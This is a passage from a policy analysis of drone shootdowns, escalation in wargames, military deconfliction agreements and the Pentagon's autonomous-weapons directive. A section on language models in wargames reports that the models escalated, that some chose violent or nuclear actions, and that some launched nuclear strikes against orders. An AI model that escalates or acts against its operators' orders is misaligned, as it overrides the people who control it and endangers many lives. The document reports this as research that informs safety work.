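All three teams that had lost a crew recommended a military strike, while none of the teams that had lost a drone did. The drone teams chose measures such as a diplomatic protest, a higher state of alert or a show of force near the border. Two left the wreckage in Katunia, one planned to ask for it back, and one would have recovered or destroyed it only if that was easy. Of the teams that had lost a crew, two were prepared to send forces into Katunia to recover the bodies. The third chose to strike a single missile site from an aircraft that would stay over Dakastan.

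Seven teams are too few to support a confident statistical conclusion, and Lin-Greenberg relies mostly on what the players said. The result would still be unlikely to arise by chance. If three of the seven teams were going to recommend strikes whether or not the aircraft had a crew, the probability that they would be exactly the three that had lost a crew is 1 in 35.

The games could not separate the effect of attacking a crew from the effect of killing one, however, because four people died in the attack on the crewed aircraft. Lin-Greenberg separated these effects in a survey of 158 American officers, some of whom read that the pilot had died and others that the pilot had been captured or rescued. The officers chose from five responses, ranging from no action to a limited airstrike on the missile site. On average, they chose milder responses for a drone than for a crewed aircraft, even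 when the pilot had survived. Officers therefore seem to treat an attack on a crew as more serious than an attack on a drone, whether or not anyone dies.

The players' discussions help to explain why. Players who had lost a drone joked about it, and one team agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator." On a team that had lost a crew, an army colonel said, "The gloves are off." But the drone teams worried more about looking weak than Lin-Greenberg had expected. One threatened to use force if Katunia shot down another drone, and planned to send fighters to escort later drones. That would have put pilots within range of the missiles that had just shot down a drone, so the next aircraft shot down might well have had a crew.

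Lin-Greenberg accepts that repeated losses could provoke a stronger response, particularly from a state with few drones. A separate game supported the idea that leaders are more willing to shoot down a rival's drone if they expect no retaliation. Restraint by the drone's owner may therefore lead to more shootdowns.

### RAND's war of thinking machines

Lin-Greenberg's players had no opponent to answer their moves. RAND, an American research organisation that does much of its work for the Pentagon, ran a game with opposing sides, described in its 2020 report *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*. The game was set in a future where China was the strongest power in East Asia and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to counterbalance it. All four countries had autonomous forces.

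The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese policy institute, has published an account of the game's moves. The American and Japanese players held a naval exercise with their ships' missile defences set to fire automatically, and the Chinese side only watched. China's AI then ordered a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The blockade confused the Americans and failed. China turned to submarine warfare and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When Japan and the United States sent out submarine hunters, China shot down some of their uncrewed aircraft.

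No one had been killed in the game until the American and Japanese players sank a crewed Chinese submarine. China then fired missiles at the allied fleets and caused casualties. The fleets withdrew, and China declared victory. The American players said that if play had continued, they would have considered attacking China's aircraft carriers.

Yuna Wong, who led the study, said in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the researchers had wondered whether robots might destroy each other without anyone much caring. Instead, she said, "The first time humans were killed, that really raised the temperature." This fits Lin-Greenberg's finding that the presence of a crew matters, but it casts some doubt on the idea that using machines keeps a crisis from escalating. In the wargame, China probably thought it safe to attack uncrewed ships and aircraft. Its opponents tolerated some of these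 losses, then responded by killing people.

RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had caused inadvertent escalation, in which one side crosses a line it did not know about or did not mean to cross. The published sequence of events is better evidence of misunderstanding than of speed. The Americans could not work out what the one-ship blockade meant, and a person appears to have decided to sink the submarine. RAND also suggested that escalation is least likely when people make the decisions and machines do the fighting, and most likely when machines make the decisions and people are in the line of fire. This hypothesis is reasonable but comes from one wargame, and other players might have used the same forces differently.

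### When language models play

Some researchers have replaced the human players in war games with language models, the AI programs behind chatbots. Armed forces are beginning to use these models for planning, so the models' advice could one day influence how a government responds to a shootdown. The best-known studies are useful here mainly because they show how much a game's set-up affects its outcome. They did not test the loss of a drone.

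In 2024, Rivera and colleagues tested five AI models in games in which eight simulated countries chose from 27 actions over 14 days. All the models escalated at least initially, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) report in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that Xu and colleagues found similar dangers in 12 newer models in 2025, and that better reasoning did not remove them. Some models launched nuclear strikes against orders.

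Other work found large differences between language models. Jensen and colleagues tested seven models on 400 scenarios, and one Llama model escalated far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared simulated players with 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The two groups responded in broadly similar ways but differed in many individual actions.

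Elbaum and Panter (2025) showed in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* that simple changes could make a model less aggressive. They ran a version of Rivera's game with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. Telling it to write private notes on ways to de-escalate before it acted cut its average escalation score by 57 per cent, from 6.37 to 2.76, and stopped its nuclear strikes. Reducing the randomness of its answers almost to zero cut the score by 48 per cent. But some escalation remained in every version, and the scoring did not measure whether a country achieved its aims, so a model that gave way on everything could have scored very well.

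In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), League and Dawson of Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, had AI players manage a border crisis between two nuclear-armed states. When the players set their own aims, they found ways out of the crisis, even after one side received extra nuclear weapons. Kenneth Payne, by contrast, had found tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of his simulations. When League and Dawson ordered the side with the extra weapons to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the players did use nuclear weapons. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and cannot say whether the goals or the free choice of moves made the difference.

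A staff officer who asks a model how to respond to a shootdown could therefore get a different answer by changing one sentence in the question. Running the model a thousand times would not reveal the problem, because every run would have the same bias. The models in the earlier studies are also far weaker than those of late 2026, so their scores are a poor guide to the answers a headquarters would get today.

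### From the game to the crisis

The 2019 shootdown is a useful check on Lin-Greenberg's games, and it ended the same way. The United States lost an expensive drone and did not bomb Iran in response. But all four drone teams in the games ruled out an immediate strike, whereas the American government prepared one and called it off late.

One reason may be that the teams represented only part of a government. Military planners offer a president options, but the president also has to deal with voters, allies and rivals in the same party, and may have made threats that are embarrassing to abandon. All of Lin-Greenberg's teams planned for the American side, and a weaker country might react differently to losing one of its few large drones. The players also had no history with Katunia, whereas the United States had decades of history with Iran.

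The players also knew that nobody would die. This could make them bolder than real officials, and League and Dawson note that games give players a strong bias towards action. It could also make them calmer, because 30 minutes around a table do not reproduce the exhaustion of a crisis or the sight of a funeral on television. Comparing two versions of the same game removes only part of this problem. Both groups share the artificial conditions, but a real death may affect people far more than one in a written scenario, in which case the games would understate the effect of having a crew aboard.

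The direction of Lin-Greenberg's result is therefore more trustworthy than its size. Officers are probably less inclined to retaliate for the loss of a drone than for the loss of a crew, but three out of three versus none out of four is not a reliable estimate of how often governments would respond by bombing. RAND's single game is most useful for finding dangers that planners had not considered, such as a blockade the other side cannot interpret.

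### Drones as a buffer

Some argue that drones make crises safer because they carry no crew. Shooting one down kills nobody, so its owner has no deaths to avenge. The owner also has less military reason to retaliate, because it can usually tolerate losing a drone and may not need to destroy the missile site that shot it down. On this view, the owner will respond mildly, which should help keep the crisis small, since crises grow when each side answers the other's last move.

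The claim about anger has the best support, from the games, the survey and Trump's own explanation. The claim about military need is weaker, because three of Lin-Greenberg's four drone teams worried about appearing weak, and the officers wanted to deter another attack even though they could spare the aircraft. Shooting down a drone can also do harm, as when a NATO missile hit a couple's house in Wyryki-Wola.

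The last step depends on how the other side interprets a mild response. After the 2019 shootdown, Iran's navy commander said that such a "crushing response can always be repeated", and President Hassan Rouhani presented the shootdown as proof of Iran's power. Both men were speaking mainly to an Iranian audience, but their remarks suggest that restraint can look like success to the side that fired. Hajizadeh left more room for compromise by suggesting that an American general or some operators might have been responsible for the intrusion, which allowed Iran to avoid accusing Trump personally.

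A month later, the United States said the warship Boxer had brought down an Iranian drone in the Strait of Hormuz, reportedly by jamming it. Iran denied losing one. The two countries could thus continue their confrontation through machines, and Iran could easily deny the loss because it had no missing pilot to account for. Those who see drones as a buffer against escalation would expect this outcome, although it did nothing to end the dispute.

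### Cheap losses and more encounters

The opposing argument also starts from the lower stakes of losing a drone, but concludes that drones could cause more crises overall. Governments that risk only a machine will send it to places where they would hesitate to send a crew. UNIDIR (2023), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, warns that armed drones may lower the political threshold for using force because they seem less risky. Neighbouring governments will shoot at drones more readily for the same reason. There will then be more encounters, and officials will misjudge some of them because they will have little time and little idea of what the drone's owner intended.

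Using drones can lead to more armed clashes even if each shootdown is less likely to cause one. Suppose an air force makes 100 crewed flights near a hostile coast, the neighbour shoots down 1 per cent of them, and 30 per cent of shootdowns lead to fighting. The expected number of armed clashes is 100 × 0.01 × 0.3, or 0.3. If it instead makes 300 drone flights, the neighbour shoots down 5 per cent, and only 3 per cent of shootdowns lead to fighting, the expected number is 300 × 0.05 × 0.03, or 0.45. The total rises because there are fifteen times as many shootdowns, which outweighs the tenfold drop in the chance that each one leads to fighting.

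The numbers are invented, and nobody has good figures for any of the three rates. Lin-Greenberg's main games tested only the last, the chance that a shootdown leads to retaliation. The game about shooting down a rival's drones offers some evidence on the second. Whether drones increase the number of flights is harder to establish, because many drones do surveillance that crewed aircraft would otherwise have done.

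The drone incursion into Poland in September 2025 is solid evidence for the claim about unclear intentions, because the allies could not prove it was deliberate. The purpose of a crewed flight can also be unclear, but it is at least possible to ask the crew.

The claim about time combines two problems. In Romania and Latvia, late detection left officials only minutes to deal with drones that were apparently flying to fixed coordinates. *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (Laird, 2020) instead examines weapons that select targets themselves and fight in swarms. Burgess Laird, a RAND researcher who contributed to the 2020 study, argues that a state facing such weapons might strike first because it feared losing its own within minutes. He also argues that leaders might lose control of a battle that moved faster than they could talk. If one side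 paused to signal restraint, the other side's machines might identify the pause as an opportunity and attack.

Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, extend the point to wars between smaller states with powerful backers. They argue that Cold War leaders often had hours to decide and could deny involvement in what their allies did, and that autonomous weapons may weaken both protections. No real clash between large autonomous forces has tested these predictions. They justify caution about future weapons more than they explain the incidents so far. Better radar would have given the Romanians and Latvians more time, but it would do little about the danger that Laird describes.

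### When the drone does the killing

The evidence that drones limit escalation comes from cases in which the drone was shot down. If a drone instead strays over a border and kills people, the neighbouring state has lost citizens and must decide whether to retaliate. Deaths led the officers in Lin-Greenberg's study to recommend strikes, so the same reasoning that predicts calm after a shootdown predicts anger here, even though the drone had no pilot.

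In January 2024, a one-way attack drone killed three American soldiers at Tower 22, a base in Jordan, and the United States responded with strikes on more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. There is no public evidence that the drone selected its own target. The case gives some idea of how strong the reaction to a drone attack can be, but it does not show how a government would respond to a mistake, because the militia that launched the drone meant to hit Americans.

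The missile that landed in the Polish village of Przewodów on 15 November 2022 is a closer comparison. It killed two people during a Russian attack on Ukraine, and early press reports blamed Russia. Within a day, Poland and NATO said it was probably a stray Ukrainian air defence missile, and the alliance took no military action. The allies showed restraint even though people had died, but they had quickly concluded that the deaths were probably a friendly country's mistake. Nobody knows how they would have acted if the evidence had pointed to Russia, or if it had taken weeks to collect.

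Such a mistake could lead to accidental or inadvertent escalation. NDU Press (2023), the publisher of the American National Defense University, describes accidental escalation as the result of events that nobody intended, whereas inadvertent escalation, as in RAND's game, begins with a deliberate act. Any escalation would be accidental if a drone lost its way and hit a block of flats. It would be inadvertent if a commander deliberately sent target-selecting drones close to a border and one attacked a vehicle on the wrong side, because the commander intended the launch but not its effect. The neighbouring country might see no difference at first, and a telephone line between the two commands would help only if the drone's owner knew what it had done.

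Autonomous target selection could make it harder to believe an owner's claim that a strike was an accident. If a standard Shahed goes astray, its owner can point to jamming and to the programmed coordinates that the drone never reached. But if an autonomous drone mistook a bus for a military vehicle and attacked it, the owner would have to persuade a neighbouring country that nobody had chosen the bus, perhaps while refusing to hand over the software. The neighbouring country might also hold the owner responsible for launching a weapon that could select its own targets.

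Researchers could test this with Lin-Greenberg's method. They would tell some teams that a foreign drone had strayed across the border and killed ten civilians, and others that a lost crewed aircraft had bombed the civilians by mistake. They could also vary whether the owner admitted the error at once and whether software had selected the target. If 30 per cent of teams in one group and 70 per cent in the other would recommend a strike, the researchers would need a little over 20 teams in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of significance. With four people to a team, that comes to about 170 officers, six times as many as took part in Lin-Greenberg's main games.

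## Agreements between armed forces on avoiding clashes in the air

Armed forces that may one day fight each other still have good reason to avoid accidental collisions. Since 1972 several rivals have agreed on rules for how their ships and aircraft should behave when they meet, though these rules were written with pilots in mind. Officers call this deconfliction, a term that covers any arrangement for keeping aircraft apart when their forces do not share a command. It requires little trust, because the rules mostly concern behaviour that the other side can see, and either side can stop following them if the other does.

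### Incidents at sea, 1972

In the 1960s, American and Soviet ships bumped into each other and their aircraft made threatening passes, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The United States proposed talks in 1968, and the two countries signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972. It applies on and over waters beyond the territorial sea, so it does not deal with aircraft that stray across a border.

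The U.S. Navy's instruction to its crews, *United States/Russian Federation Incidents at Sea and Dangerous Military Activities Agreements* (2008), lists what the agreement forbids. Crews may not simulate an attack by aiming weapons at the other side's ships or aircraft, or fire flares dangerously towards them. They may not shine searchlights into a cockpit or onto a ship's bridge, use lasers harmfully or deliberately interfere with communications. Aircraft must keep a safe distance, especially from ships launching or landing aircraft. Ships must signal before they start launching or landing aircraft, according to the European Leadership Network's *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro Atlantic Area Annex* (2016). Each side must normally give three to five days' notice of actions that could endanger ships or aircraft.

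Naval officers handle most disputes themselves through the complaints procedure. An American crew that suspects a breach reports it at once, then has 15 working days to send a chronology, a chart and, if possible, video, which the Navy considers by far the most convincing evidence. Officers can raise the matter with the Russian naval attaché and at an annual meeting, but under the instruction they must not describe these exchanges as diplomatic protests. The procedure depends on crews' reports, and in 2022 the U.S. Navy complained that crews were reporting too few incidents, which weakened its position at the meetings.

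Article I defines aircraft as "manned" craft, so the agreement does not protect drones. Shugart (2024) points out in *Uncrewed but Confident* that the Russian fighters that dumped fuel on an American Reaper over the Black Sea in 2023 would have broken the agreement if the Reaper had had a crew. Deleting "manned" would extend the agreement to drones. A Reaper's remote pilot could then follow most of the rules by keeping a safe distance, showing lights and answering the radio through equipment on the aircraft, but a standard Shahed flying a set route could not.

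The agreement made collisions between the two navies rarer and less severe, according to Shugart's *Autonomy and International Stability* (Center for a New American Security, 2024). It did not end them, and in 1988 Soviet warships deliberately bumped American ones. Twelve NATO members, including the United States, signed agreements of this kind with the Soviet Union, according to the European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union*. Poland, Romania, Finland and the Baltic states, where the drones of 2025 and 2026 came down, are not among the twelve.

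### Dangerous military activities, 1989

A second agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union covers what the first left out, including accidental border crossings. The *Agreement on the prevention of dangerous military activities* (1989), in the United Nations Treaty Series, requires the two armed forces to try to prevent four activities in peacetime when they are near each other. These are entering the other's territory by mistake or through force majeure, using lasers harmfully, obstructing the other side in an agreed "Special Caution Area", and interfering dangerously with its command and control networks.

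A crew that realises it may cross the border must keep trying to contact the other side. For radio calls to other aircraft or air traffic control, it uses the emergency frequencies 121.5 or 243 MHz. If the radio fails, the crew uses visual signals. The other side gives instructions and whatever help it can, and the crew then leaves or goes to a designated place. There, the other side must look after the crew, protect the aircraft and help repair it. If the other side notices the aircraft first, it must keep trying to contact the aircraft's armed forces to warn them and ask what is happening.

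The agreement defines aircraft as "any military aircraft" except spacecraft, which on a plain reading includes drones. But the clause on border crossings fits drones badly because it describes "personnel and equipment" entering together, and a drone has no one aboard. A remote pilot could still make the radio calls, but for a Shahed the only useful call would be from one headquarters to another. The agreement allows for this if radio contact fails, but its channel between the two high commands runs through defence attachés, which may be too slow. Romania had about 14 minutes to respond to the drone that hit Galați.

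The clause on interference suits drones much better. It covers anything that hampers the signals a force uses to control its equipment, so jamming a Reaper's satellite link would count if it could damage the aircraft. A force that learns it is causing such interference must stop it quickly. But the clause would not have kept Ukrainian drones out of Latvia, because it binds only Russia and the United States, and Russia was jamming the drones of a country it was at war with.

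### The American and Chinese rules of 2015

American and Chinese officials signed rules for encounters between their military aircraft on 15 and 18 September 2015, according to the Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Rules of Behavior* (2015). The rules are an annex to a non-binding 2014 memorandum. *U.S., China agree to avoid unintended war* (Tordesillas, 2015) summarises the duties. Pilots should identify themselves and state their intended manoeuvres, in English and on the international distress frequencies. The intercepting pilot should keep a safe distance, and the other pilot should avoid reckless manoeuvres. Neither pilot should approach too fast to stay in control, restrict the other's room to manoeuvre or endanger anyone with a laser.

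Under the annex, aircrew should also avoid "uncivil language or unfriendly physical gestures". The Diplomat's *US China Military Agreements Dodge Deep Differences* (2015) treated this rule as comic, and it does not constrain drones themselves. Southeast Asian defence ministers adopted similar rules in 2018, including the sentence about gestures, according to the Singapore Ministry of Defence's *Guidelines for Air Military Encounters*.

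The China specialist Bonnie Glaser called the annex a landmark in *Obama-Xi summit produces landmark deal to reduce dangerous military encounters* (Glaser, 2015). The lawyers Kraska and Pedrozo, in *The US-China Arrangement for Air-to-Air Encounters Weakens International Law*, thought it harmful. The annex uses "should" for things the law already requires of pilots, and it encourages them to talk while stating that they have no obligation to. Kraska and Pedrozo are right that it adds no legal duties, but two pilots closing on each other still benefit from using the same frequency, since both want to survive. That incentive is weaker when one of them is flying a drone from a ground station.

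Shugart finds the annex's rules on avoiding collisions ambiguous for uncrewed aircraft, with little guidance on what two drones should do when they meet. In an annex to a separate memorandum, the Department of Defense and China's defence ministry set out how to notify each other of military crises over their existing telephone link. Shugart writes that China has tended to treat such links as a reward for good American behaviour, which makes them least available when relations are at their worst.

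### Flight safety over Syria

When Russia began bombing Syria on 30 September 2015, American aircraft were already operating there. On 20 October the two countries signed a memorandum on flight safety, which they have not published. The Pentagon said the memorandum required professional flying, specified radio frequencies for crews and set up a telephone line on the ground, but did not involve sharing intelligence or targets. The line linked the American air operations centre in Qatar with Russia's air base at Hmeimim, near the Syrian port of Latakia.

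Both governments have acted as if their procedures cover drones, though outsiders cannot check how the memorandum treats them. In July 2023 the United States accused Russian pilots of ignoring agreed procedures when they harassed Reapers over Syria, while Russia complained that American drones were flying without coordination. Radio and airmanship rules depend on a pilot, remote or on board, but officers on each side can discuss an autonomous drone's planned flight by telephone before it takes off.

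Russia and Israel also had a telephone line. On the evening of 17 September 2018, Israeli F-16s bombed a target near Latakia while a Russian Il-20, a crewed reconnaissance aircraft, was flying nearby. Syrian air defences fired back, and one of their missiles hit the Il-20, killing all 15 people on board.

The Russian defence ministry said that Israel had called at 9.39 p.m., only a minute before the attack, and had warned of strikes in northern Syria, although Latakia is in the west. Israel disputed this account. It said its jets had already left when Syria fired, and blamed the Syrian crew for shooting carelessly.

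According to Russia's timeline, the missile hit the Il-20 at about 10.03 p.m., 24 minutes after the call. At roughly 10 km a minute, the aircraft could have been more than 200 km away by then. If Russia's account is right, giving officers the wrong region did more harm than warning them late, because they could not tell which way to send the aircraft.

The other problem was that the Syrian missile crew was not on the call between Israel and Russia. Even if Israel's information had been perfectly accurate, Russia would still have needed to make sure that its ally did not fire at the wrong aircraft. Russia later promised Syria equipment that would let Syrian air defences identify Russian aircraft.

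### What Ukraine tells the Baltic states

Israel had a reason to call late, since an early warning to Russia might have reached Syria and given it time to prepare. Ukraine faces the same difficulty when it sends drones past the Baltic states towards Russian oil ports.

On 9 June 2026, the day after a French fighter shot down a drone over Latvia, President Volodymyr Zelensky signed two documents in Tallinn. One was a declaration with Estonia on air defence, the defence industry and exchanging experience, and the other was an agreement to strengthen Latvia's defences against drones (Xinhua, *Ukraine, Baltic countries deepen drone cooperation amid airspace concerns*, 2026). *Ukrainian Drone Veterans Head to Baltics* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026) reported that Ukraine would send drone specialists to Latvia the following week to help assess its needs. European Pravda reported that Zelensky also said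 Ukraine's long-range attacks on Russia would continue and that Russia sometimes diverted the drones. In August UNN reported that the Baltic Sea states were planning a task force to exchange data quickly and respond to drone attacks.

None of these outlets reported a plan to share Ukrainian flight routes or identification codes, though the governments could have agreed to one in secret. In November a Lithuanian military official could still only guess that a drone over the country had strayed from a Ukrainian attack, which suggests that Lithuania, at least, was not receiving Ukraine's routes.

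A drone's planned route reveals its target, arrival time and perhaps its launch site. If the route leaked, Russia could move its air defences into the drone's path. Identification codes are risky too, because Russia could recover the equipment from a one-way attack drone that crashed on its territory, and the drone's replies in flight could reveal its position. The Baltic governments also have a reason not to ask for this information. Russia already accuses them of letting Ukraine use their airspace, and if Latvia, for example, held Ukrainian flight plans, it would find it much harder to deny knowing about the flights.

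General warnings have a similar drawback. Suppose that Ukraine attacks the ports on five nights out of ten, and warns Latvia on those five nights and on three quiet ones to confuse any spy. On a night with a warning, the chance of an attack is five in eight, or about 63 per cent, compared with 50 per cent overall. A Russian spy who saw the warning would learn exactly as much as the Latvians. If Ukraine sent a warning every night, neither the spy nor Latvia would learn anything from it.

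A late warning would do Ukraine less harm. Drones flying from Ukraine to the Gulf of Finland take hours to approach Latvia, and Russian radar has probably been tracking some of them for a while by then. Half an hour's notice, or about 93 km of flight at 100 knots, would give Latvia time to launch fighters and alert residents without disclosing the target. Belarus gave Poland a roughly similar warning in September 2025, which Poland found useful.

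Ukraine could also identify wreckage faster. It took three days to acknowledge the drones that entered Latvia on 7 May. Confirming a drone's type and serial number after a crash would reveal very little to Russia and would help a neighbouring government determine whose drone had hit its territory.

### An agreement for autonomous aircraft

All these arrangements assume that a person decides what an aircraft should do when it meets another. In CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an international autonomous incidents agreement, which would set rules for systems that make some of those decisions themselves. Unlike the treaties under discussion for autonomous weapons, it would regulate encounters but not the weapons themselves.

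One proposal models rules for autonomous aircraft on the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement and on prize law. Prize law developed from the twelfth century to govern warships and privateers, which spent long periods out of contact with their governments. It specified which ships they could attack, how they had to mark themselves and how they had to treat captured crews. An autonomous aircraft is also out of contact when its link fails, but it cannot interpret a vague order as a sea captain could.

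Few people have worked on the details of agreements of this kind. *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*, by the charity Founders Pledge, describes a $100,000 grant to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) to study whether such an agreement was feasible. After one workshop, a participant guessed that people had spent more hours that day on confidence-building measures for these systems than in all previous years.

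Horowitz and Scharre suggested that states mark autonomous systems with paint, lights or radio broadcasts. Paint is of little use at night or to a missile crew 30 km away. A broadcast works at that distance but may reveal the aircraft to an enemy. They also warned that "levels of autonomy" are hard to define and that a mark people trusted but misunderstood could be worse than no mark. A signal that an aircraft cannot answer the radio or change course might be more useful, because a nearby pilot would then know what to do.

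States could also tell each other when they send autonomous aircraft into disputed areas, and keep a hotline for questions. Such notices would show a rival roughly where to look, so states would probably accept them more readily for patrols than for attacks. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, describes the agreement mainly as a forum for sharing such information. This aim is more modest than a full set of rules and easier to achieve.

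An agreement could also set keep-out areas. Horowitz and Scharre mention airliner routes, demilitarised zones and the airspace above exclusive economic zones. Keeping drones off airliner routes would address the UAE's complaint about slow drones among its arrivals, a problem that requests for advance notice to civil controllers have not solved. Keep-out areas above exclusive economic zones would probably fail because the United States insists on freedom of overflight there. States might also refuse to keep out of a disputed area for fear of weakening their claim to it. Shugart therefore prefers temporary zones, announced in a crisis, where uncrewed aircraft would fly unarmed. A drone that has lost its position could still enter a keep-out area by mistake.

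The most ambitious proposal is that autonomous systems should never fire first. A state would announce that its aircraft will fire back if attacked, and other states would do the same. If every state kept to this, none would start a fight, but that depends on software recognising an attack correctly. If an aircraft mistakes harmless behaviour for an attack once in 10,000 encounters, and there are five encounters a day, the chance of at least one wrong shot in a year is 1 − 0.9999¹⁸²⁵, or about 17 per cent. The rule would then allow the other side's aircraft to fire back.

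### Could a state fake a malfunction?

Shugart suggests a way for a state to announce that an uncrewed system has "gone rogue" and is no longer under its control. A government could, however, attack deliberately and then blame the software.

Any government can claim that its drone malfunctioned, so the claim alone proves nothing. A report is more convincing if making it would undermine a deliberate attack. For example, the owner could call before the drone does any damage, give its last position, speed and remaining fuel, and invite the other side to shoot it down. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of all damaging intrusions are deliberate, and that 90 per cent of owners whose drones had malfunctioned would make such a report, but only 20 per cent of attackers would. Once the neighbour received the report, the chance that the malfunction was real would rise from 50 to about 82 per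 cent (0.9 ÷ 1.1). This illustrates why an early report is far more convincing than an apology after the explosion.

A government that disowns a drone should expect to lose it, just as disowning fighters on the ground can lead to their destruction. In February 2018 an armed force attacked a position in eastern Syria where American troops were stationed. The American defence secretary, Jim Mattis, later told the Senate that Russian commanders had said the attackers were not theirs, and that he had then ordered the force destroyed. Russian mercenaries were reportedly among the dead.

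A state that only wanted to test a neighbour's radar might accept that loss, since it would still learn how the neighbour responded. False reports also become less tempting with repetition, and neighbours would reasonably expect the owner to ground similar drones, share flight data and pay for the damage. Honest owners also have reason to stay quiet, because an owner who admits that jamming disabled a drone shows the enemy that its jammer works. The owner of a Shahed or a silent Molniya may not know that anything has gone wrong until the neighbour calls.

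### Checking the behaviour, not the code

Another objection is that no government will let a rival inspect its software, and that an inspection would prove little if the owner could change the code afterwards. Horowitz and Scharre reply that other states can watch what an aircraft does. Radar can show whether it stayed out of an agreed area or approached too closely, but not whether a person or a computer was flying it.

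Shugart's 2024 report for CNAS sorts possible rules by how easily outsiders can check compliance. Outsiders can often check an aircraft's position, movement, markings and broadcasts, and sometimes its weapons. They cannot readily check whether it is flying autonomously, what it will do if attacked, or how many others are nearby. A rule that all armed uncrewed aircraft must stay 20 km from a disputed island is therefore fairly easy to check, while one that applies only to autonomous aircraft is not. A promise never to fire first is harder still to check, because others would learn that it was false only when the aircraft fired. Shugart also notes that a rival may provoke an uncrewed system just to see how it has been programmed.

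Even if compliance could be checked reliably, states would still be tempted to cheat. Horowitz and Scharre note that submarines in the First World War had to surface to follow prize law, which exposed them to attack, so navies abandoned the rules. Requiring a drone to transmit its position in wartime would create a similar problem by exposing it to attack. Horowitz and Scharre's proposal is more promising for peacetime patrols, when the drone's owner often wants others to see it.

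Russia Matters' *Ground Rules for the Age of AI Warfare* argues that now is a good time for an agreement, because the technology is useful enough to matter and an agreement could still shape how it develops. Shugart recommends that the United States first unilaterally apply its existing commitments with China to uncrewed aircraft, then seek small amendments, and later a fuller agreement. His draft would let either side suspend the rules at any time, except for a ban on putting nuclear weapons on uncrewed systems. Scenario exercises suggested that governments might suspend the rules in a serious crisis, because they would want to use drones to pressure each other without risking lives.

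## Rules on autonomous weapons: the Pentagon directive and the Geneva talks

An agreement on encounters between autonomous aircraft is still only a proposal, but the Pentagon has had a policy on autonomous weapons since 2012, and diplomats have been discussing them in Geneva since 2014. Both efforts mainly concern how much people must decide before a weapon attacks. Most of the drones that crossed borders in 2025 and 2026 were apparently flying to places that people had chosen, so it is not clear that either set of rules would have kept them out.

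### How the Pentagon classifies weapons

The Pentagon's policy is Directive 3000.09, whose latest public text is *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023). It classifies weapons by who selects the target. Autonomous weapon systems select and engage targets by themselves, but some are "operator-supervised", meaning an operator can stop an attack. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected, although it may track them and home in on them by itself.

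By these definitions, a standard Geran-2 is at most semi-autonomous, because its crew enters the coordinates, while a Harpy is autonomous. The Molniya drones at Zaporizhzhia are the best-documented case of drones selecting their own targets, but they might not count as one under the Pentagon's definition, because people reportedly chose the petrol station and left the point of impact to the software. The drones were semi-autonomous if the target was the petrol station, since the software was only guiding them in, but autonomous if the target was a propane tank that the software picked out.

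A specific target group has to be a particular set of objects, such as one formation of enemy tanks, rather than a model of tank, so a drone ordered to attack any Leopard 2 would be autonomous. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a brigade that sends a swarm of drones to attack a tank formation seen 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. The definition leaves it unclear whether the drones may then hunt for the tanks one by one. This could matter a good deal near a border, since a tank moving at 40 km/h covers about 13 km in 20 minutes and could by then be in another country.

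### What "human judgment" requires

Under the directive, commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible, because the US government thinks the right level depends on the weapon and the circumstances. Judgment is also distinct from control, so a commander who decides when, where and why to launch a weapon may have exercised enough judgment even if nobody approves the individual target.

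The United States therefore does not ban weapons that select their own targets, although news reports often claim that it does. A Pentagon official added to the confusion in June 2026 by saying that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop" (NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). That may be how American forces operate, but the directive allows a weapon to attack without further approval if senior officials have cleared the system.

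The Pentagon's policy chief, its head of research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve such a weapon before formal development. Before it enters service, the policy chief and the vice chairman must approve it again, along with the head of acquisition. A weapon needs a new review if its software, targets, operating environment or the enemy's likely countermeasures differ substantially from those covered by the approval. A target-selecting drone approved for a desert with little jamming would presumably need a new review before flying along the Baltic coast.

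Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this senior review, as are several kinds of defensive system, including operator-supervised ones that protect bases and crewed ships or aircraft from sudden or massed attacks. The deputy defense secretary can also waive the review for urgent military need, but must now tell Congress about any waiver.

Other governments learn very little from this process. In 2023 the Pentagon told reporters that it could not comment on the review of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). The directive also binds only the Department of Defense. *New US policy on autonomous weapons flawed*, from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, notes that the directive does not cover the CIA, which has played an active part in armed drone operations abroad.

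### An area that the commander defines

The requirement most relevant to borders is that testing must provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If the weapon can't do so, it must stop the attack or get an operator's input before continuing. Semi-autonomous weapons must meet this requirement too, so it would cover a one-way attack drone flying to fixed coordinates.

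The area is whatever the commander intended, and the directive does not mention borders, overflight or neutral states. Every such weapon needs a legal review that covers all applicable international law, so these issues could still come up there. A Pentagon lawyer could ask how often a long-range drone might end up in a neighbouring country, but the directive does not specifically require lawyers to ask this.

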